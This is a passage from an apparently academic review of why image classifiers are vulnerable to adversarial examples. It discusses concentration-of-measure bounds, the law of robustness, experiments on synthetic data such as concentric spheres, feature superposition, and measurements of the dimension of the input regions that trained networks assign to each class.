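A robust classifier may not exist even if each class is concentrated in a tiny region, since two classes could occupy the same one. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own region and these regions stay mostly separate when expanded by 2ε. In one of their examples on the sphere, all the points of one class lie within 0.1 of a chosen point and become denser towards it, while the other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density at the chosen point is infinite, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information, but a flat boundary classifies both classes robustly. Pal and colleagues'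 theorem does not provide a way to find such a classifier for real images.

The density bound becomes uninformative when the data are even slightly concentrated. Images that stay within the middle 99 per cent of every pixel's range occupy 0.99^3072 of the cube, or about 4 × 10^−14. Their density is then so high that the bound guarantees nothing at a distance of 1. But such a small restriction is unlikely to make the images much safer, so we can't conclude that data are safe when the bound fails.

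Shafahi and colleagues called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the distance. They also showed that higher dimension alone does not reduce the best possible robustness. If we replace every pixel of an MNIST digit with a b by b block of identical pixels, the dimension grows by a factor of b² and the L2 distances between images grow by a factor of b. The best possible robustness also grows by a factor of b, so it stays the same relative to those distances. Ordinary networks became more fragile on the enlarged digits, which must be due to their training. As the theory predicts, adversarially trained networks withstood changes about twice as large each time the width of the image doubled.

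In the same experiments, CIFAR-10 was far harder to defend than MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two have almost the same number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this partly to the greater variety of natural images, which spreads each class over more of the space. This explanation is plausible, but they could not measure U for either dataset.

Other papers raise the same problem with the theorems in general. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that the arguments fail if natural images lie deep inside their class regions, far from where most of the volume is. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) objects that the early theoretical papers gave no experimental evidence that their assumptions hold for real data.

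Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate how robust a classifier with a given error rate can be. Their method searches for a set that contains that share of the images and has as few other images as possible within a distance ε of it. A classifier that erred on exactly this set would be as robust as its error rate allows. Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary, because the distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they estimated the highest possible robust accuracy at above 93 per cent, compared with about 82 per cent for the earlier method.

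That leaves about 19 points between the best network and the limit from concentration, so concentration explains at most a small part of today's failures. Networks may not reach 93 per cent, however, because the search chooses the least harmful set of errors it can find, and nobody has shown how to train a network that makes only those errors. The search also ignores the labels, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are needed to work out the true limit. For instance, if a network's mistakes cluster on ambiguous images, and those images are scattered among the clear ones, the limit would be lower.

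### The directions that lead off the manifold

Data that occupy little volume make robustness possible, but they also leave most of the space without training examples. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) analysed this using the codimension, the ambient dimension d minus the dimension k of the data manifold. For a CIFAR-10 class with an intrinsic dimension of 20, the codimension is 3,052.

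A robust classifier has to be correct at every point within ε of the manifold. These points form a tube that has all d dimensions of the input space, while the manifold has only k, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube.

Adversarial training makes the network correct in a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls cover a vanishing share of the tube as the codimension grows. Concentration of measure explains why. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume is close to the centre along any particular direction, at a distance of roughly ε/√d. The ball extends a distance ε along the manifold, but almost none of its volume is out there. Covering the tube with balls of the same radius takes a number of samples of at least order

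((d − k)/2π)^(k/2)

for each flat patch of the manifold with sides of length ε. With d = 3,072, this is about 3 × 10^13 samples if k is 10 and about 7 × 10^26 if k is 20. The largest training set in Bartoldson and colleagues' study had 5 × 10^8 samples.

Training balls with a larger radius than the tube require far fewer samples. Along a flat manifold, balls of radius 1.41ε cover a tube of radius ε if every point of the manifold is within ε of a sample. For k = 20, a regular grid achieves this with about ten million samples per patch, and the number no longer depends on d. This works only if the larger balls do not reach another class. The number of samples is also still exponential in k, since a manifold ten times as wide in each of 20 directions needs 10^20 times as many.

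Robustness also depends on the classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the examples are dense, each one's region extends far off the manifold, as robustness requires. For two parallel flat classes, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method guaranteeing correct answers only inside balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples as nearest neighbours. This factor is 32 for k = 10 and 1,024 for k = 20.

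These results assume that a network could do anything outside the training balls. In practice, the best adversarially trained networks resist attack on most test images after training on far fewer samples than the covering argument requires, so they must extend what they learn to the gaps between the balls. The theorem identifies where errors can remain after training, but experiments are needed to find how many do. Later sections describe such experiments, including one on data from two concentric spheres and measurements of the dimension of the regions that networks assign to each class.

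Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also used concentric spheres to prove that one boundary cannot always be best against both L2 and L-infinity attacks. In 3,072 dimensions with radii of 1 and 1.3, the best L2 boundary is 0.15 from the inner sphere. By their formula, the best L-infinity boundary comes within about 0.014 of the inner sphere in L2 distance. A network that does well against one attack and badly against the other may therefore have learned the best boundary for the attack it was trained against.

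### The law of robustness

The covering argument concerns the number of examples, while *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) concerns the number of parameters a model needs. Counting equations suggests that n parameters are enough to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting the points smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data.

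In simplified form, if a model with p parameters fits n noisy data points in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order

√(nd/p)

The full theorem has three conditions:

- The parameters must not be enormous, and small changes in them must have a limited effect on the model's output.
- The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which here means that the output of any smooth function is close to its average for almost all inputs. The probability of a deviation of t or more must be at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for some constant c. A mixture of several such distributions is also allowed.
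- The labels must contain some noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the model must fit the training labels more closely than the noise level. It has to memorise part of the noise.

To sketch the proof, suppose that the labels are random, each +1 or −1, and choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs concentrate near a single value, so outputs near at least one of +1 and −1 must be rare, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Fitting the data requires the rare output at a fixed share of the n points, so the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging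 gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A model that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10 if it has 1.5 million parameters, and at least about 1 if it has 150 million. These estimates leave out unknown constants and assume that the inputs are about 1 apart and the labels are −1 and +1. For a score of 1, the Lipschitz constant then guarantees a safe distance of at most about 0.1 in the smaller model and about 1 in the larger.

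The law makes size necessary for a smooth fit, but not necessarily sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke showed that about nd parameters can be enough for random points on a sphere, by placing a smooth bump at each training point with a height that matches the label. The points are far apart, so the bumps do not overlap. This function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but a new random point would almost certainly lie outside all the bumps, where the output is zero. A model can therefore satisfy the law and be useless on new data. The law also does not imply that training will find a smooth fit where one exists.

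Bubeck and Sellke note that the law can be avoided by stopping training before the model memorises noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Large synthetic datasets may have a similar effect. The record CIFAR-10 network was trained on each synthetic image fewer than two times on average, so it had little opportunity to memorise labels, and the law may not apply to it. Copying a large robust model into a small one does not avoid the law, because a small model with p parameters can still represent only about e^p functions.

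The largest uncertainty is what to use for d. If the data lie near a manifold, the relevant dimension may be the manifold's intrinsic dimension, and Bubeck and Sellke prove this under certain conditions. With d = 20, the CIFAR-10 requirement falls from 154 million parameters to one million, and even the smallest network in Bartoldson and colleagues' study has six times that many. The law would then not explain the present gap in robust accuracy. The true figure might be higher, because a manifold that is small in extent behaves as if it had more dimensions.

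Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a comparison they called highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10 to 90 per cent at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at about three million. If MNIST's effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires between one and ten million parameters. The agreement is loose, and the comparison mixes L2 theory with L-infinity tests and training error with test error. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gave a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to one billion. That requirement is based on a guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would bring the requirement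 below a billion.

### Other data, and classifiers

Isoperimetry is a strong assumption for images, and the measurements by Prescott and colleagues give reason to doubt it. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) removed this assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They proved that, for any data within a bounded region, a model that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/p). This bound no longer includes the factor d, so it would allow a smooth fit of CIFAR-10 with about 50,000 parameters. Wu and colleagues note that networks with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly, and they see this as evidence that the larger requirement is unnecessary for real images. They also state that a large model is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

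Their other bound shows that, for models of any size, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d). Some of the n points in a bounded d-dimensional space must lie close together, and the function has to be steep to fit different noisy labels on neighbouring points. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is no constraint. For 500 million points filling a 20-dimensional region, it would be 2.7. Wu and colleagues conclude that too much data can harm robustness and suggest reducing the training set in such cases. In the scaling studies, however, more images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those networks did not have to memorise noise in every image, so the results do not contradict the bound, but the advice looks wrong for this kind of training.

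A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without moving any decision boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary. It proves that, under isoperimetry, a classifier whose training error is below the best achievable error rate has a class stability of at most order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n. With p equal to n, this is 1/√d, or about 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. Keeping the average distance near 1 takes about nd parameters, as in the original law.

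This version covers networks with discontinuous outputs, including those that contain step functions. The basic proof applies only to a finite set of classifiers. For a continuous range of parameters, von Berg and colleagues use a stricter measure, the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which does not change when the scores are rescaled.

They also trained fully connected networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached at least 99 per cent. Class stability generally rose with width and then levelled off. This fits the law but is weak evidence for the threshold at nd, because many other explanations also predict an increase with size. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The stability figures also come from attacks, so they may overstate the true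 distances.

Von Berg and colleagues cite mixed earlier results on whether having enough parameters guarantees a smooth fit. It does for very wide networks that stay close to their initial weights during training, but not for random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in robustness because of how they are built and trained, so geometric methods, such as designing networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, could still help.

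Huang's *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026), the most general recent framework, assigns each point on the data manifold an escape energy, the size of the smallest allowed change that takes the point to a decision boundary. The share of the data with an escape energy of at most δ is the share that a perfect attacker with budget δ could push to the boundary. Huang treats separately whether a particular attack can find such a change using the information available to it along the way. AutoAttack scores reflect both the vulnerable share and the attack's ability to find these changes. The theory gives precise terms for that distinction and for how the vulnerable share grows with the budget, but it does not add another limit on robustness. Huang describes its scope as structural rather than algorithmic, and it gives no method for computing escape energies in a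 trained network.

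## Experiments on data whose geometry is known

The theorems about high dimensions depend on properties of natural images that nobody can measure exactly, such as the shape of the data manifold and the distance between classes. Some researchers therefore construct their own data sets, so that they know the manifold and the correct label of every point. They can then change one property at a time and see whether robustness changes. For example, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) uses two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3 in a space with many more dimensions than the circles need. Adding dimensions to the space raises the codimension but doesn't change the circles, the gap between them or the 1,000 training points on each. With photographs, changing the resolution or the subject would alter several of these properties at once.

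### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a data set of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, usually known as Adversarial Spheres. Points on the inner sphere, of radius 1, belong to one class, and points on the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, belong to the other. A classifier can label every point correctly just by checking whether the input's length is above or below about 1.15.

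A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack using a modified version of PGD still found errors. This version rescales the point to its original length after every step, which keeps it on its sphere and so preserves its correct label. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

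A distance of 0.18 is small compared with 1.25, but even the best possible boundary is only 0.15 from the inner sphere. The errors on the sphere itself are surprising, because the correct answer there is never in doubt and the network had seemed to make no mistakes.

With the same training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors, but in 100 dimensions the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

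A simpler network shows how such errors can arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation, and training sets the α's. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. At the point of the inner sphere that lies on axis i, the sum is just αᵢ, so a perfect network needs every α to be at most 1. The outer sphere requires every α to be at least 1/1.3², or 0.59. At a random point of the inner sphere, however, each squared coordinate is around 1/500, and the sum is close to the average of all the α's. The network can therefore be right almost everywhere as long as that average is in the correct range, even if most of the individual values are wrong. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside the range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error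 rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

With 50 million training points, all 500 values were correct and the adversarial examples disappeared. More data was enough for this network, whose design suited the task. But when Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that started with correct values, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which hardly depends on rare points near the axes.

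Gilmer and colleagues also proved a version of the concentration result for this data set. If a network misclassifies a fraction e of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. They trained 60 networks of three designs, with up to 29 million weights, and compared them with this limit at various points in training. All were close to the limit, so their errors were about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed. Making such a network more robust would therefore require reducing its error rate.

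This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because their error rates were too low to measure. For an error rate of one in ten million, the formula gives a distance of 0.23, so the two-layer network's 0.18 is somewhat below the limit, and the gap is larger if its true error rate is far lower.

The spheres can also be classified robustly without knowing in advance the rule that separates them. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. Linking all pairs closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 connects the inner sphere and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small attack does not change which group a point falls into. Ordinary networks are therefore vulnerable on this data set because of what they learn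 and how they learn it.

### Changes along the manifold and away from it

Adversarial changes to photographs usually look like noise, which suggests that they move images off the data manifold. Many explanations of adversarial examples start from this idea and from the lack of training data off the manifold. For instance, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that the decision boundary lines up with the image manifold early in training and then forms small dimples around images with different labels.

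Testing this requires data whose manifold is known explicitly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built such a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it as a 28 by 28 pixel image. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold is the set of images the program can draw.

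Stutz and colleagues attacked their networks with ordinary PGD and then searched the manifold for the image closest to each adversarial example. The closest image was almost always the original one, so the attack had moved away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random change to the image would also leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. The transformations have six degrees of freedom and the image has 784 pixels, so only about 9 per cent of a random change's length (the square root of 6/784) would lie along the manifold. The experiment confirms that ordinary attacks go off the manifold, but it doesn't show that they have to in order to succeed.

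Next, Stutz and colleagues ran PGD on the settings of the drawing program instead of the pixels, so that every result was a properly drawn letter. This attack also fooled the networks, though successful changes were harder to find and usually altered the pixels more. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of these on-manifold attacks fell along with the ordinary test error. The success rate of pixel attacks barely changed, except on adversarially trained networks. This exception fits the gains from extra images in the scaling law for adversarial training.

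These results count against any explanation that relies only on directions off the manifold. On FONTS and on the spheres, an attacker could stay on the manifold, so moving every input back to the nearest point on it would not stop the attack. Stutz and colleagues regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has searched for. More data reduces these errors, and so did training on them, which also improved accuracy on clean images. For small pixel changes, the off-manifold directions still seem to be the larger problem, since attacks there need less change and extra data does not help an ordinarily trained network resist them.

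### Adding dimensions that carry no information

If off-manifold directions cause vulnerability, adding more of them should make a network easier to attack. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested this on simulated clusters. When they fixed the intrinsic dimension at 100 and raised the ambient dimension, a smaller L2 change to the inputs was enough to reduce accuracy to 10 per cent, and a smaller share of each attack lay along the manifold. When they fixed the ambient dimension at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension, the network became more robust.

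Haldar and colleagues also put a grey border around MNIST digits. The border is the same on every image, so it leaves the distances between digits unchanged, and a network that ignored it would be exactly as robust as before. The trained networks became easier to attack as the border widened, though for L2 attacks the effect eventually levelled off. They attribute this to the weights on the border pixels. If a pixel always has the value 0.5, a weight w on it adds 0.5w to a unit's total for every image. This acts like any other constant during training, so nothing pushes w towards zero, but an attacker can exploit the weight by changing the pixel.

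In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added dimensions to CIFAR-10 images by spreading out the pixels and filling the gaps between them with a constant. In their main experiment, each image grew from 32 by 32 to 160 by 160 pixels, of which 24 in every 25 were filler. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47 to 95.63 per cent. Accuracy under AutoAttack was zero, but resetting the filler to its constant value after the attack and before classification raised it to 86.25 per cent.

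Bai and colleagues conclude that the network has steep boundaries along the added dimensions, meaning that its loss rises quickly as the filler changes. Their experiment supports this well. They also conclude that such boundaries are a necessary drawback of higher accuracy, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

The network trained on normal images already had an accuracy of only 0.01 per cent under AutoAttack, so it had almost no robustness to lose. The figure of 86.25 per cent is not a robust accuracy, because the attack was not adaptive. An adaptive attacker could put all the changes into the original pixels. Bai and colleagues present the reset as a diagnostic, not a defence.

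The results at other spacings are harder to reconcile with a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. When every second row and column was filler, clean accuracy was still 95.13 per cent, but resetting the filler did not raise accuracy under AutoAttack above zero. The attack had succeeded through the original pixels, so the gain in accuracy did not depend on making the network vulnerable through the filler.

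A likely reason is that the first layer slides a small filter across the image two pixels at a time. With a spacing of two, some filter weights always land on filler, which is zero, so they receive no training signal and shrink. With a spacing of five, every weight lands on image pixels in some places and filler in others, so a network that responds to the image must also respond to the filler. Bai and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that uneven sampling blurs what the network learns about the filler. If the filter weights are responsible, the steep directions are a side effect of the architecture.

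### Features that share dimensions

Vulnerability can come from how a network stores information internally, as well as from the geometry of its inputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of fur, and researchers often model it as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. In a layer with m units, at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular. Superposition occurs when the layer stores more than m features, using directions that are not all perpendicular.

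Take three features stored in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. The inner product of any two is −0.5. To read off a feature, the network takes the inner product of the stored point with that feature's arrow. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the reading for the first is

a₁ − 0.5a₂ − 0.5a₃

Raising one feature therefore lowers the readings of the other two by half as much. This interference does no harm when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the input exactly.

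An attacker can make all the interference shift a feature's reading in the same direction. Suppose a feature counts as present when its strength is above 0.5, and the true strengths are 0.7, 0 and 0. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2 does best by lowering the first feature by 0.163 and raising each of the others by 0.082. The first feature is still present, with a true strength of 0.537, but the network misses it because its reading is only 0.455. Without superposition, the reading would equal the true strength, and the attack could succeed only by lowering that strength to 0.5 or less, so that the feature was no longer present.

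In this example the overlap multiplies the attacker's effect by √1.5, or 1.22. If k features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(k/m), which is 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied a network that compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. The amount of superposition depends on how sparse the features are, so they could control it by changing the data. As superposition increased, so did the damage from an attack of fixed relative size. They then tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the models they compared, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the non-robust model as in the robust one.

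Vulnerability depended on more than the amount of superposition. It dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and adversarially trained models were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are more robust than others.

The three arrows show why that is plausible. Suppose the network only has to identify the strongest feature. The first reading minus the second is 1.5(a₁ − a₂), and the third feature cancels out, so the network always gets the answer right. Now suppose the third arrow is turned so that it is at right angles to the second and has an inner product of −0.87 with the first. With strengths of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the readings are 0.35, 0.2 and −0.52, and the network picks the first feature. An attacker who raises the third feature to 0.2 lowers the first reading to 0.18 and leaves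 the second at 0.2. The network then picks the second feature, although the first is still the strongest.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small linear networks on a task of this kind, where the correct class is the one with the most evidence. To turn class j into class k, the best attack changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c · (w_k − w_j), where w_c is the direction of class c. PGD's attacks closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. A value of 1 means the same direction, and random directions scored 0. The match is expected because in a linear network the formula is the gradient that PGD follows.

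When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded without also changing the correct answer. The arrangement of features also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. When the features in the data were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged them differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When a strong pattern of correlation between features made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98 per cent transferred.

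Stevinson and colleagues then turned to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and squeezed the layer before the class scores into a few dimensions. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Dimensions before the class scores | Correlation of predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy |
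| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

Some of this pattern is expected with only two dimensions, because there are few ways to get from one class to another, and any successful attack has to push the other scores in roughly the predicted way. The correlation also describes the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. In the ten-dimensional network, which has room for every class and is the most like an ordinary one, the overlaps predicted very little. Heavy weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made them predictive without an explicit squeeze by reducing the effective number of dimensions. As that number fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

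Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks short of capacity. The spheres experiments also suggest that superposition may not be necessary, since the ellipsoid network's errors came from badly set coefficients along 500 perpendicular axes.

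### From constructed data to photographs

Conclusions from constructed data can fail on real images. Gilmer and colleagues found that networks trained on the spheres were about as robust as their error rates allowed, but this did not hold for MNIST. There, they looked for a set of errors as far from the images as possible on average, and chose a half-space at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1 per cent of the images, and the average distance to it was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Its errors were about five times closer than the half-space, so a better method could make the network more robust without making it more accurate. The results differed because the spheres extend equally in all directions, while the digits vary far more in some directions than in others.

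It is also hard to tell whether an attack on a photograph has left the manifold. Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold of handwritten letters, either from each image's 50 nearest neighbours or with a generative model. When they used a generative model for photographs of faces, most of its on-manifold examples did not look very realistic. An image that such a model places on the manifold may therefore be off it.

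Superposition is harder still to study in large networks, because nobody can yet set its level directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's outputs down into a few active features at a time. These reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but could have another cause. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that the effect of adversarial training depends on the task. The training increased the number of features stored in networks with spare capacity and reduced it in networks short of capacity. Robustness therefore does not always require less superposition.

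The role of dimension is also unsettled for real images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input dimensions grows, across several image data sets and network designs. They leave open whether this comes mainly from the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

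## Measuring the regions that trained networks assign to each class

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues studied the role of dimension without changing the inputs, by measuring how much of the input space networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet assign to each class. They argue that these regions have far more dimensions than the sets of images people would put in the same classes, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

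### Sampling a region and estimating its dimension

The perceptual manifold of a class is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with high confidence, which for CIFAR-10 meant a probability above 0.9. A network's manifold for "cat" can contain photographs of cats and any static that the network confidently labels as a cat.

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold is a solid set with all 3,072 dimensions, although the word "manifold" suggests a thin surface. A network's output changes continuously, so if the network assigns an image a probability of 0.95, it assigns a probability above 0.9 to every image close enough to that one. But a region that is long in 20 directions and extremely thin in the rest behaves in most respects like a 20-dimensional set. Salvatore and colleagues estimate this effective dimension.

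Each sample starts as an image of uniform random noise. Gradient ascent then changes the pixels in small steps to raise the log-probability of the chosen class, keeping every value between 0 and 1, and stops once the class probability reaches the threshold. The method resembles PGD without a limit on the total change. Repeating it up to a million times gives a cloud of points for each class.

The first estimate of dimension is the participation ratio. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the cloud's covariance matrix are its variances along a set of perpendicular directions, and the ratio is

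(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the variance is the same in k directions and zero in the others, the ratio is k. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18, or 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

The second estimate, called two nearest neighbours, uses the distances from each sample to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ^−d. The second neighbour is more than 10 per cent farther away than the first in about 91 per cent of cases on a line, but in only 15 per cent of cases in 20 dimensions. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed distances. The number of samples required grows exponentially with d, so for networks the method gives only a lower bound, which was still rising at a million samples.

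### From 3,060 dimensions to 250

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. With ten distinguishable steps in each direction, a set that spans 20 directions contains 10^20 distinguishable images, and a set that spans 3,060 directions contains 10^3060.

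The result was similar on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values. With a probability threshold of 0.8, the regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 for the nine classes tested, compared with about 20 for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI network that measures how well an image matches a written description. For descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", the participation ratio was again above 130,000, and the samples looked like noise. As a control, they searched for images that matched a string of random letters, and the images they found also looked like noise. CLIP can therefore confidently match noise to a meaningless description, so we may learn little about a concept from the size of the region that is supposed to represent it.

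The main evidence on robustness comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to about 74 per cent. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. For the most robust, the participation ratio averaged about 250 over the ten classes and the neighbour estimate about 150, still far above natural images. The classes of a single network differed widely:

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio for some classes | Appearance of the samples |
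| --- | --- | --- |
| 43.21% | 3,016 (frog, the highest), 1,397 (dog, the lowest) | Unrecognisable |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable |

The recognisable samples are the most striking result, because the search started from noise and nothing in it favours realistic images. But most samples looked like noise even for robust networks, and recognisable ones appeared only where the dimension was lowest.

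The lower-dimensional regions were also not much closer to natural images in other respects. Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions in which the samples varied most with those in which natural images vary most. For the most robust networks, the overlap was only slightly above chance.

### Why dimension could affect distance

A region that extends in nearly every direction seems likely to pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise with a toy model in which the region is a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. The ellipsoid's centre c and the starting image x₀ are independent random points in the cube of valid images.

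1. Each coordinate of a random point has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x₀ − c has mean zero and variance 1/6.
2. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions. Moving within it cannot reduce the distance in those directions, which contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance.
3. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about √(d/6), and concentration of measure keeps it close to that value. If the ellipsoid reaches that far, these directions add nothing. If not, they add the square of the shortfall.

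Treating the ellipsoid as a sphere whose radius R is the root mean square of its half-axes gives

E[dist²] ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the second term is zero for any R above 1.8, and the expected squared distance is about 509. When d = D, the first term is zero. Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50 for that case, but the formula gives about 11 if the half-axes are spread evenly between 6 and 30. The difference is probably because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, since calculating the expected squared distance directly for an ellipsoid with those axes gives about 52.

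The formula also shows that dimension matters only if the region is large. When R is zero, the two terms sum to D/6, or 512, for any d. At full dimension, the squared distance falls from 11 to zero as R rises from 19.3 to 22.6. Even the model's full-dimensional ellipsoid is typically 3 to 7 away from a random image, while the farthest corner of the 8/255 box is only 1.74 away.

In the trained networks, the average squared distance the search covered was near zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The 600 is above the model's maximum of 512, possibly because the search does not take the shortest route and tends to push pixels towards extreme values. For the truck class, Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from natural images of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly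 correlated across networks.

These distances are much larger than those in an attack. Every attack within the 8/255 limit has a squared distance of at most about 3, and even the best networks fail on about a quarter of test images within that limit. The search requires an image that the network assigns to one particular class with a probability of 0.9, which is harder to reach than an image for which some wrong class is merely the most likely, as in an attack.

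### What the starting noise contributes

Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072 before the search begins. If the search barely changes the images, the samples will look high-dimensional whatever the shape of the region. For example, when the average squared movement is 1 or less, the participation ratio cannot fall below about 2,700. The measurements of distance and dimension are therefore not independent when the distance is short.

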